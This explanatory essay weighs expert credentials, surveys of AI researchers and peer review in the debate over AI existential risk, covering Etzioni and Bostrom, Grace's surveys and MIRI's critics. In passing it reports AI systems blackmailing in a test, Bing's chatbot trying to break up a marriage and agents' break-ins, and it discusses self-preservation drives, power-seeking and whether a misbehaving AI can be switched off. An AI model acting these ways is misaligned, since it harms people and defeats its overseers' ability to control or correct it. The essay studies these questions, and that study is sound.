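Ballantyne thinks these defences rarely succeed. If someone's evidence settled the matter, it would be strange for informed people to go on arguing. Skills often fail to transfer, and a person with good skills would still lack the other field's evidence. The first defence, that the other field is worthless, sometimes works, and Ballantyne uses it himself to dismiss astrology. But it is hard to know that a field is worthless without learning a good deal about it. Machine learning researchers rely on this defence when they dismiss writing about superintelligence as science fiction, and MIRI relies on it when it says that the details of deep learning make little difference.

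A more modest way to work across disciplines is to make conditional claims, so that neither side has to pretend to know the other's subject. A philosopher can argue that if training gives a system long-term goals, the system will have reason to avoid being switched off. Machine learning researchers can then study whether training does give systems such goals.

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a blogger objects that Ballantyne never addresses who decides who is a trespasser. Medical researchers could run trials and show that Pauling was wrong about vitamin C, but the people who want to exclude outsiders from the debate over AI risk are often parties to it.

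### What people who train models know

Besides having seen many plausible ideas fail, people who train models know how much an experiment can depend on its setup. Collins and Evans describe a 1984 demonstration in which Britain's electricity authority crashed a train into a flask for spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the authority's chairman told television viewers that if this didn't convince them, nothing would. Other experts noticed that the organisers had removed the wheels from the wagon carrying the flask and the rails beyond the point of impact, either of which might have made the damage worse if left in place. People who hear that an AI model blackmailed someone in a test are in much the same position as those viewers, unless they have built such tests and know what to ask about them.

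Field's survey paper quotes the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's description of two approaches to AI safety. Engineers start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or seem likely to get worse. Philosophers think about the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible today. The philosophers' approach is useful if future systems are very unlike present ones, but its arguments may concern machines that nobody ends up building.

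*More Was Possible*, Collier's 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the core of MIRI's case comes from blog posts written mostly between 2005 and 2008. At the time, Yudkowsky expected programmers to design an AI by hand and doubted that neural networks would get far. He has since admitted that he was wrong about neural networks. Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, objects that MIRI's conclusion has not changed at all, even though companies now train huge networks on human writing.

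The book argues that AI systems will have strange goals because developers grow them instead of designing them. Collier replies that in 2006, when Yudkowsky thought developers would design AI, he already expected strange goals because he believed a system's values would change drastically as it improved itself. If disaster is equally likely whether developers design AI or grow it, then growing it is no evidence of disaster. She adds that learning from human writing might give models something like human values. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up a journalist's marriage, but developers have since made such hostility very rare. That is some evidence that training can correct bad behaviour, though the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are evidence that it doesn't do so reliably.

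Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI but said he could not speak for Yudkowsky with authority, answered this objection in an online discussion. He said Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build superintelligence, and that his guesses about neural networks were a side issue. Sabien said the argument depends on how powerful a system is and how precisely its makers can set its goals. He argued that a system powerful enough to end all wars or invent ways of greatly extending life would be extremely hard to make safe by any method. He thought deep learning makes things worse, because MIRI considered the problem hard even for a machine whose builders understood every part.

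This answers the charge that MIRI failed to notice deep learning. A person can consistently think that disaster was 90% likely with hand-built AI and is 98% likely now. But the argument doesn't make experience with neural networks irrelevant. Sabien allows that the method could matter if one method made it possible to set a system's goals reliably. Researchers who train models are trying to find out whether deep learning can become such a method.

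Sabien also compares the situation to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. People can predict that Stockfish will win even though they can't predict its moves. The example illustrates the value of greater ability well, but people can make that prediction because programmers built Stockfish to win and it has beaten strong players many times. The dispute is about whether a superintelligence would be humanity's opponent at all.

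Collier also objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humanity gets only one real attempt at controlling a superintelligence, so lessons from weaker systems won't carry over. She thinks this requires a sudden jump in ability, which the book hardly defends, and that people will have many chances to learn if AI improves more steadily. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, someone who appears to be Collier wrote that MIRI's case might be plausible without the jump, but that she could not see how it would be certain.

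A 1941 experiment that Ballantyne describes helps explain the disagreement. Psychologists had boys shoot a BB gun at an underwater target, after teaching some of them how water bends light and makes a submerged object appear to be somewhere it isn't. When the psychologists changed the target's depth, the boys who had learned this needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did. Practice on today's models may be like practice at one depth, while MIRI believes it knows the principle that also applies to future models. But physicists had tested the law of refraction thoroughly before the boys learned it, and nobody has been able to test MIRI's principle in the same way.

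### The "wrong experts"

Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* applies the credential challenge to the critics themselves. Under the heading "Wrong Experts", he says that most AI researchers are not AI safety researchers and that knowing how to develop AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. An expert on cement, he adds, may know nothing about where to put a building's emergency exits. He answers the complaint that many safety researchers don't write code by saying that people don't need to work in a laboratory to understand that biological weapons could cause a pandemic.

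The cement example is fair, and Collins and Evans would agree with the principle, but Yampolskiy applies it unevenly. In the same paper, he says that the opinions of people without formal training in AI safety should be heavily discounted, and he includes web developers and psychologists among these sceptics. By that rule, Yudkowsky's opinion would also count for little, since he has no formal training either.

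The larger problem is deciding who the right experts are. If they are AI safety researchers, the field is judged by its own members, and since sceptics seldom join it, a survey of them will find agreement even if the arguments are bad. Collins and Evans use Stephen Turner's contrast between physicists, whose authority almost everyone accepts, and theologians, whose authority only believers accept. Machine learning researchers also certify one another, but anyone can see whether a translation program works.

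Yampolskiy comes close to treating disagreement as a disqualification. He writes that a sharp mind can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced, which implies that anyone unconvinced has studied too little or lacks a sharp mind. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort sceptical views by "the type of mistaken thinking involved" in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with almost the same title, so they class each objection as a mistake before they examine it.

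Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also give reasons. The computer scientist Michael Littman had compared proposing safety mechanisms for human-level AI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. They reply that AI systems already act in the world, so people can work on safety as the systems develop. This is a good reply, and progress since 2023 has strengthened it. But Littman was making a serious point about when safety research becomes possible, and he deserved an answer without the diagnosis.

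Accepting Yampolskiy's choice of experts would not lead someone to Yudkowsky's view. Collier reports that most AI safety researchers now have important disagreements with MIRI and are much less convinced that one AI will suddenly overpower everyone. These disagreements are more informative than the researchers' agreement that AI is dangerous, because the field attracts worried people. That would explain why they call the danger serious, but not why they doubt that disaster is nearly certain.

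### What AI specialists know about the arguments

Field's 2025 survey gives the "wrong experts" charge some factual support. Field sent it to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Participants rated their own knowledge and their agreement with nine statements, which Field based partly on Yampolskiy's classification of objections. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from the fellowship that funded it.

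About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78% in the paper's abstract, 77% in its results). This is weaker support for the warnings than it sounds, because 43% in the same survey agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. A researcher can consistently think that colleagues should pay attention to a danger and that activists exaggerate it.

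According to the abstract, only 21% had also heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Others had heard the name or knew a little. Although most participants were unfamiliar with the term, 51% agreed with much of the idea, that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

The least concerned participants were the least familiar with the safety concepts. For example, 41% of those who knew little or nothing about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than people) agreed that humans could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept better. Some of that gap comes from the safety researchers. There were probably seven of them, because their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, and if so, none of them can have agreed with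 the statement. If all seven knew the concept, about 21% of the others who knew it agreed, which is still well below 41%. But with so few people, two or three different answers would change that figure considerably.

The correlation doesn't show who is right, because it would probably appear whether the arguments were good or bad. Good arguments would worry the people who study them, but if the arguments were bad, most readers would stop early and only those who were impressed would go on to learn the vocabulary.

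Field's survey included a better test. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages, so people who were already worried could not choose the more worrying text. The passages included an excerpt by Russell on AI risk and a Wired article that avoided the subject of extinction. When Field asked about the nine statements again afterwards, opinions had moved slightly towards concern, but he found no significant difference between the passages. He could easily have missed a real effect, because only 87 of the 111 participants got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, and the reading took less than five minutes. A significant difference would have shown that Russell's excerpt persuades AI researchers, but they could still be wrong to be persuaded.

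## The 2016 dispute over Nick Bostrom and the surveys of AI researchers

People who dismiss warnings about AI often say that the real experts aren't worried. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, sceptics used to say that only crackpots believed in the danger, and later said that real experts never did. In response, the post lists researchers who did, including David McAllester, who had more than a hundred publications and thought machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves. The list shows that some experts believed in the danger, but measuring how common that view is requires a large survey. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni conducted one to argue that Bostrom was wrong about what researchers believed.

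### Etzioni's poll

In September 2016 Etzioni, then chief executive of the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". By 2019 the magazine had softened the headline to "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". The subtitle contrasted Bostrom with "the people who should really know". Etzioni complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from opinion surveys, and offered a survey of his own.

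The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had sent one anonymous question to 193 of its fellows on his behalf that March. Fellows are researchers whom the society has honoured for important work, usually over ten years or more. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the answers of the 80 fellows who replied, a response rate of 41%:

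| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two answers and reported that 92.5% of the fellows put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. To get from there to his headline he needed two more premises:

1. Nearly all the fellows think superintelligence is more than 25 years away or will never arrive.
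2. Anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon.
3. Anything beyond the foreseeable horizon is not a threat to humanity.
4. Therefore few of the fellows think superintelligence is a threat to humanity.

Etzioni took only the first premise from the fellows and supplied the other two himself. A fellow who rejected either of those two could answer "more than 25 years" and still be very worried. Only the 20 fellows who answered "never" had ruled out the danger.

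Etzioni didn't fully accept the third premise himself. In an interview with Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, he said that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but was neither urgent nor imminent. He pointed out that his institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam, and that none of the about 8,000 teams that entered had scored above 60%. This was good evidence that AI in 2016 was far from human-level and a reasonable basis for saying that the danger wasn't urgent, but the claim in the headline was much stronger.

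The article also quoted one fellow who expected superintelligence to take centuries, and another who called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the "Donald Trump" of AI. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* also quotes the second fellow.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell answered in the same magazine. Their article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, began with the argument of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had written that his case did not depend on a breakthrough being near, or on anyone's ability to predict when one would come, so even a perfect poll about dates would not have affected it. He argued that a superintelligence could be disastrous whenever it arrived, and that people should start preparing well in advance.

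Their main objection was that Etzioni had not asked anyone about danger, whereas Bostrom had. Bostrom and a colleague had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, among others, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. The subtitle was therefore wrong to imply that Etzioni, rather than Bostrom, had asked the people who should know.

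Dafoe and Russell also denied that the two sets of dates conflicted. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had thought it would take more than 25 years to reach a 50% chance of human-level AI, so anyone who knew his results would have expected most of Etzioni's fellows to choose "more than 25 years". Russell, one of the fellows polled, had chosen that answer himself, and Bostrom thought the surveys put too little probability on late dates. Etzioni's reasoning would imply that neither of them thought superintelligent AI was a threat. Dafoe and Russell noted that a headline writer could as easily have used the same data to announce that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

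They rejected the second and third premises too. They argued that most of the damage from climate change was also decades away, and that few people would call that a reason to ignore it. On the foreseeable horizon, they recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is possible, but it is only one case, and anyone who used it to dismiss expert doubts about every technology would usually be wrong.

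Etzioni had repeated a familiar complaint that pessimists overlook AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting cheap electricity. The charge was also an odd one against Bostrom, who expected enormous benefits if people learned to control AI.

Finally, Dafoe and Russell called the article an ad hominem attack on Bostrom under the pretext of disputing his survey. The Trump comparison was an insult that had no bearing on the argument. Bostrom had reported what AI researchers thought, so his own discipline mattered only to whether he had run the survey properly. The contrast with "the people who should really know" would have been fair if he had instead asked readers to take his own word for when AI would arrive. Dafoe and Russell then appealed to credentials themselves, naming Alan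 Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky as luminaries who had pointed to the risks. Naming them answers a claim that no expert is worried, but it doesn't show that the worry is correct.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He said he should not have quoted the fellow who compared Bostrom to Trump, and that Bostrom had accepted his emailed apology. He maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data, and that his article had offered unique data. He thought he and his critics agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but said they still differed on many details. He did not explain how asking the fellows about dates could show what they thought about danger.

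### What Bostrom had asked

Dafoe and Russell called Etzioni's survey inferior to Bostrom's. His question was certainly worse for the purpose, but his sample of eminent researchers was better. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how they sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then asked respondents to assume it would exist one day and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last two columns give the average probabilities:

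| Group | Replies | Extremely bad | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 18% | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 24% | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 6% | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 8% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 18% | 31% |

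Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the overall figure, about a one in three chance of a bad outcome. But two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and were more interested than most in whether machines could match humans. Members of the Greek association and the most-cited authors, who mostly did ordinary technical work, put the chance at about one in five. Dafoe and Russell's "more than half" of the most-cited authors could have been as few as 15 people.

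Müller and Bostrom told those authors in the invitation that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered, but 71 of the 100 did not. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at the first conference, refused because he thought the questionnaire was biased and any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. If others declined for the same reason, the survey overstated how seriously researchers took the subject. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them to answer, but only three did, which is too few to learn anything from.

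The paper also describes a poll from the early 1970s, in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the future of their field. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual machine takeover of human affairs thought the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Yudkowsky was not yet born, so he could not have influenced their answers.

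### The surveys by Grace and colleagues

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since run much larger surveys. She and her colleagues write to everyone they can reach who recently published at leading AI conferences, so they don't have to decide who counts as eminent. In 2016 they heard from 352 of 1,634 researchers, and in 2022 from 738. In October 2023 they wrote to 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, or 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

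Nearly everyone answered a question much like Müller and Bostrom's, about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Many respondents therefore held both views, which Etzioni's poll could not have shown.

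Grace and colleagues also gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The results in 2023 were:

| Cause of the outcome | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

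The average answer to the first question was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The average was far above the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Half the respondents answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged about 27% to 32%. Describing the field as agreeing on 5% would be misleading.

### How far the wording changes the answer

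The second row of the table should not be higher than the first, because if people lose control of AI and this causes extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so two groups of researchers with consistent views would have produced this result only by chance.

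The difference is smaller than it looks from the medians. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents say 10% or more. Here that share rose only from 47% to 51%. Quoting the 10% figure alone, or saying that the risk "doubled" when respondents thought about control, overstates a difference of four percentage points.

Wording has much larger effects on dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. These are nearly the same event, yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The format of the question also mattered. Respondents who gave a year for a set probability put the 50% point for tasks 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for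 a set year put it 34 years away. Etzioni drew his line at 25 years, between those two estimates, so a different phrasing might have given him a different majority.

Researchers also disagree widely about dates. The blog Slate Star Codex pointed out that in the 2016 round, several respondents were almost certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it no more than a 20% chance by 2100.

A 2023 forecasting study raises a more serious doubt about the 5%. Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some participants the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". These participants' answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage. People who say "5%" may often mean only that extinction is unlikely.

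In *FAQ*, Grace replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that many respondents gave figures well above 5%, which are hard to explain as failed attempts to write a tiny number, and that she knows of no other study with this result. These are good reasons to doubt that the true median is one in a million, but they don't justify trusting the difference between 5% and 1%. Grace could test how much the format matters by giving the "1 in X" version to a random share of her next respondents.

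### Who answers

The people who run these surveys have ties to the AI safety community, and those who share its worries may be more likely to reply. Self-selected samples can be very unrepresentative. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median audience member put the risk at about 50% before hearing the speakers. In a 2025 survey of people who wanted to forecast AI progress, three-quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, according to the research group Epoch AI. Among the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023, no more than 38% did.

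Grace took precautions against this. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk, and she offered respondents $50 to give people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit in protest over the extinction questions. In 2022 she tried invitations with the logos of Oxford, MIRI and other organisations, and the response rates hardly differed.

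Her best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest. The median risk estimate was still 5% among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", so the result can't be due to people who were already committed to worrying about AI.

But this also weakens the 5% as expert testimony. If people who can hardly remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer probably owes little to expertise. This fits Field's finding that many AI specialists barely know the arguments. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or slightly higher numbers, though they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

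In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. A respondent can hold this view and still put the risk at 5%.

Surveys by other researchers have produced lower numbers. Grace and colleagues cite one by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, who questioned 524 machine learning researchers in 2019 and found a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. Julian Michael and colleagues asked computational linguists in 2022 whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 36% agreed, but about 95% of the survey's target population didn't take part.

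### Surveys since 2023

Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. Researchers still treat her 2023 figures as standard. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares them with the answers of 241 language models to the same question. The models' higher figure adds little to the researchers' 5%, since companies train language models on human writing, including a great deal about AI risk.

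The AAAI, whose fellows Etzioni had polled, published its own survey in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that more than three-quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to human-level AI, and presented the result as support for LeCun. As in 2016, the question was about how AI would develop, not what it might do to people, so someone could agree with LeCun about scaling and with Hinton about the danger.

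*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that in the newest survey, from autumn 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Grace's 2023 survey, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion has probably moved, which would not be surprising after the events of July 2026, but the two questions differ and the respondents may too. Treating the 2026 majority as a forecast of extinction would repeat Etzioni's mistake in the opposite direction, because researchers who want to slow down might be more worried about jobs or cyberattacks.

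### What a count of opinions can establish

Even a survey with a low response rate can refute the claim that only outsiders worry. In 2023, 2,704 published AI researchers answered the question about AI's long-run effects, and 38% of them, or about 1,030 people, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, those 1,030 would be less than 6% of the people Grace contacted, but they would still be researchers with recent papers at the field's best conferences. Saying that a majority of the field shares their concern requires assuming that the people who didn't reply think much like those who did. Grace has given good reasons to believe that the two groups don't differ greatly, but nobody has shown it.

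Etzioni's challenge to Bostrom's credentials rested on the view that the public should listen to AI researchers instead of philosophers. By that standard, the public should hear that the median researcher who replied gave catastrophe about a 1 in 20 chance. Bostrom's claim that the problem deserves serious work is well within the range of opinion among those researchers, 70% of whom wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Their answers give much less support to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose near-certainty of catastrophe is a good deal further from the median than outright dismissal is.

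None of this shows that 5% is right. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that these predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. A larger sample would measure the average opinion more precisely, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most researchers share.

Researchers' answers are more useful on questions closer to their work. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median respondent gave only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on AI systems doing this, so the answer counts against their confidence more directly than the 5% does. But 61% thought it unlikely that users of AI in 2028 could learn the true reasons for a system's choices, which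 supports Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that developers don't understand what they are building.

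## Publication records and peer review

A survey can count how many researchers take AI risk seriously, but many of those who answer have never studied the arguments. Peer reviewers have to read an argument closely and tell an editor what is wrong with it. Critics who say that Yudkowsky and Soares have published little often mean that nobody has tested the case for catastrophe in this way. Their charge runs roughly as follows:

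1. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to restrict AI worldwide, by force if necessary.
2. People who ask for this much should first show that their argument survives criticism from specialists who don't already agree with them.
3. Peer review is the normal way to show that.
4. Yudkowsky and Soares have put very little of the argument through peer review.
5. Therefore governments should not act on it yet.

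It is reasonable to want sceptical specialists to test an argument before governments act on it. Peer review is only one way to do this, and it is not especially demanding, since a few reviewers decide only whether a paper deserves to be published. A lack of review also does not show that an argument is bad.

A missing publication counts more against an argument if its author tried to publish it. Suppose half of all arguments on a subject are sound, and journals accept 50% of the sound ones they receive and 10% of the unsound ones. If every author submits, an unpublished argument has a 36% chance of being sound, so the lack of publication is evidence against it. If only one author in ten submits, the chance is 49%, and the lack of publication is almost no evidence either way. A published argument has an 83% chance of being sound in both cases.

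Yudkowsky made his case mostly on blogs and in books, so its absence from journals is only weak evidence against it, though it also lacks the support that acceptance would have given it. The figures also hold only if people with weak arguments are as willing to face reviewers as everyone else. If people with sound arguments submit them half the time and others submit theirs one time in ten, the chance that an unpublished argument is sound drops to 43%.

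### Why so little went to journals

Defenders say journals had no place for the subject. This was a fair excuse in the early 2000s but soon became weaker. By 2012 the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, had compiled an annotated list of journals that might publish papers on AI risk. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, mentioned the list in a comment on Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012).

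They also say that review is too slow. In Transformer's late 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". That is a good reason to release a finding about the latest model before it is reviewed, but a poor reason never to submit the general case for catastrophe, which Yudkowsky has been making for more than two decades. A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update made this objection to a commenter who had defended blog posts as faster. Authors can also post a preprint immediately and send the same paper to a journal, as the Singularity Institute often did.

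A third defence is that online forums offer another kind of criticism. Muehlhauser wrote in *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI* (2012) that nobody working on the subject waited for papers to come out. ("Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence with goals that are good for people.) He had just spent three hours discussing it with Yudkowsky and two others, and thought they had covered more than a 20-page paper could because they shared a lot of unwritten background. He was probably right about the speed, but a critic who wasn't in the room couldn't examine that background, which may have contained the weakest assumptions.

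The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, also has gatekeepers. To join, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, and according to Transformer the moderators don't regard a job in AI alignment as enough. The members may be excellent judges of detail, but they are unlikely to include people who reject the forum's basic assumptions.

David Krueger, the Montreal professor who later spoke on Sanders's panel, asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. According to Transformer, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. None of these reasons suggests that reviewers couldn't judge the work.

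Peer review in computer science has serious faults. Reviewers are unpaid and overloaded, and so many hand the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, has condemned the practice. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes two critics of the AI industry, the researchers Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who think that a few wealthy industrialists constrain what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If so, papers critical of AI companies would be harder to publish there, whatever their quality. Acceptance is therefore weaker evidence than it should be, though this doesn't strengthen the case for relying on a forum's approval instead.

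### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long explanation of why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, which people had kept asking him to evaluate. Karnofsky, who later helped run Open Philanthropy, had at first assumed that his doubts came from a layman's misunderstanding. He changed his mind after reading most of what the institute had published and talking at length to its supporters and to well-informed sceptics, none of whom clearly answered his main objections.

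One of Karnofsky's objections concerns what peer review can do. He imagined that the institute had designed a superintelligence, written what it believed was an airtight proof that the machine's goals were safe, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. On this view, reviewers can find mistakes in a theory but can't make up for a lack of experiments.

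Karnofsky also complained that the institute ignored the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps is a tool because it ranks the possible routes and leaves the driver to choose one. An agent would act on its own ranking. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default. That prediction looks poor now that companies compete to sell agents, but his objection was reasonable in 2012, and the institute had not published the clear reply that a reviewer would probably have demanded.

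Karnofsky also saw no qualifications or achievements suggesting that the institute's staff were suited to the job they had set themselves. He wanted to see them do something difficult that outsiders could recognise as a success, such as inventing a commercially useful product or persuading impressive people of their specific claims. He did not ask for degrees. Supporters had pointed to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but Karnofsky could find no statement in which either agreed with the institute's views, and from their speeches he thought they disagreed. He also noted that the staff published few papers for a group of their size and spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and training in rationality.

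He also worried that when people weren't persuaded, the institute tended to conclude that those people were less rational instead of re-examining its argument. A group that reasons this way can't learn from critics, whether they are blog readers or journal referees.

Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not rebutted in clear writing. His comment listed what had changed since September 2011. The institute, which had published very few peer-reviewed papers before then, expected to publish more in 2012 than in all previous years combined. It had also hired the philosopher R. A. Briggs to explain its theory of rational choice for a leading philosophy journal. Muehlhauser called the theory the institute's major public technical breakthrough, but nobody had written it up in a form most specialists could follow.

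Karnofsky had offered to read up to 50,000 words of official response. The institute sent him 13,940, including Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012). Some readers found this reply thin, and one complained that the answer to every question seemed to be in something Yudkowsky had yet to write. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never claimed to be good at managing people, which is a different skill from identifying the right mathematical problems. He said that donors should probably fund another charity if his writings hadn't convinced them that he could identify those problems. This was a fair request to judge him by his work, but Karnofsky had read most of it and still needed specialists to tell him whether the mathematics was any good.

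### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, and set up what amounted to a private peer review. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it thought especially good, all from its "Agent Foundations" programme. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff. Four of the results dealt with how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove, and one with how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

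The foundation had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that had been written up as papers. The foundation also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result, on "logical induction", got no outside review because it had not been written up and MIRI wanted it kept confidential. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their assessments.

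The reviewers thought most of the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers thought the five results together were about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They didn't generally think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for safety, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning underlies today's leading systems, so this judgement looks sound a decade later.

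The exception was the paper on systems that reason about themselves, which its outside reviewer said relatively few computer scientists could have written. It was also the only one of the five to have appeared in conference proceedings. One case can't establish much, but the conference's reviewers and the foundation's reviewers both picked out this paper, which suggests that specialists could recognise good work from MIRI when it fell within an established subject.

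MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had far more time for discussion. If that was true, the unfavourable verdict was no evidence against the research. But a group doing poor work could make the same prediction and would also be right. Christiano had thought about these problems longest and was the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand them better, but people who find a research programme promising may also spend longer thinking about it.

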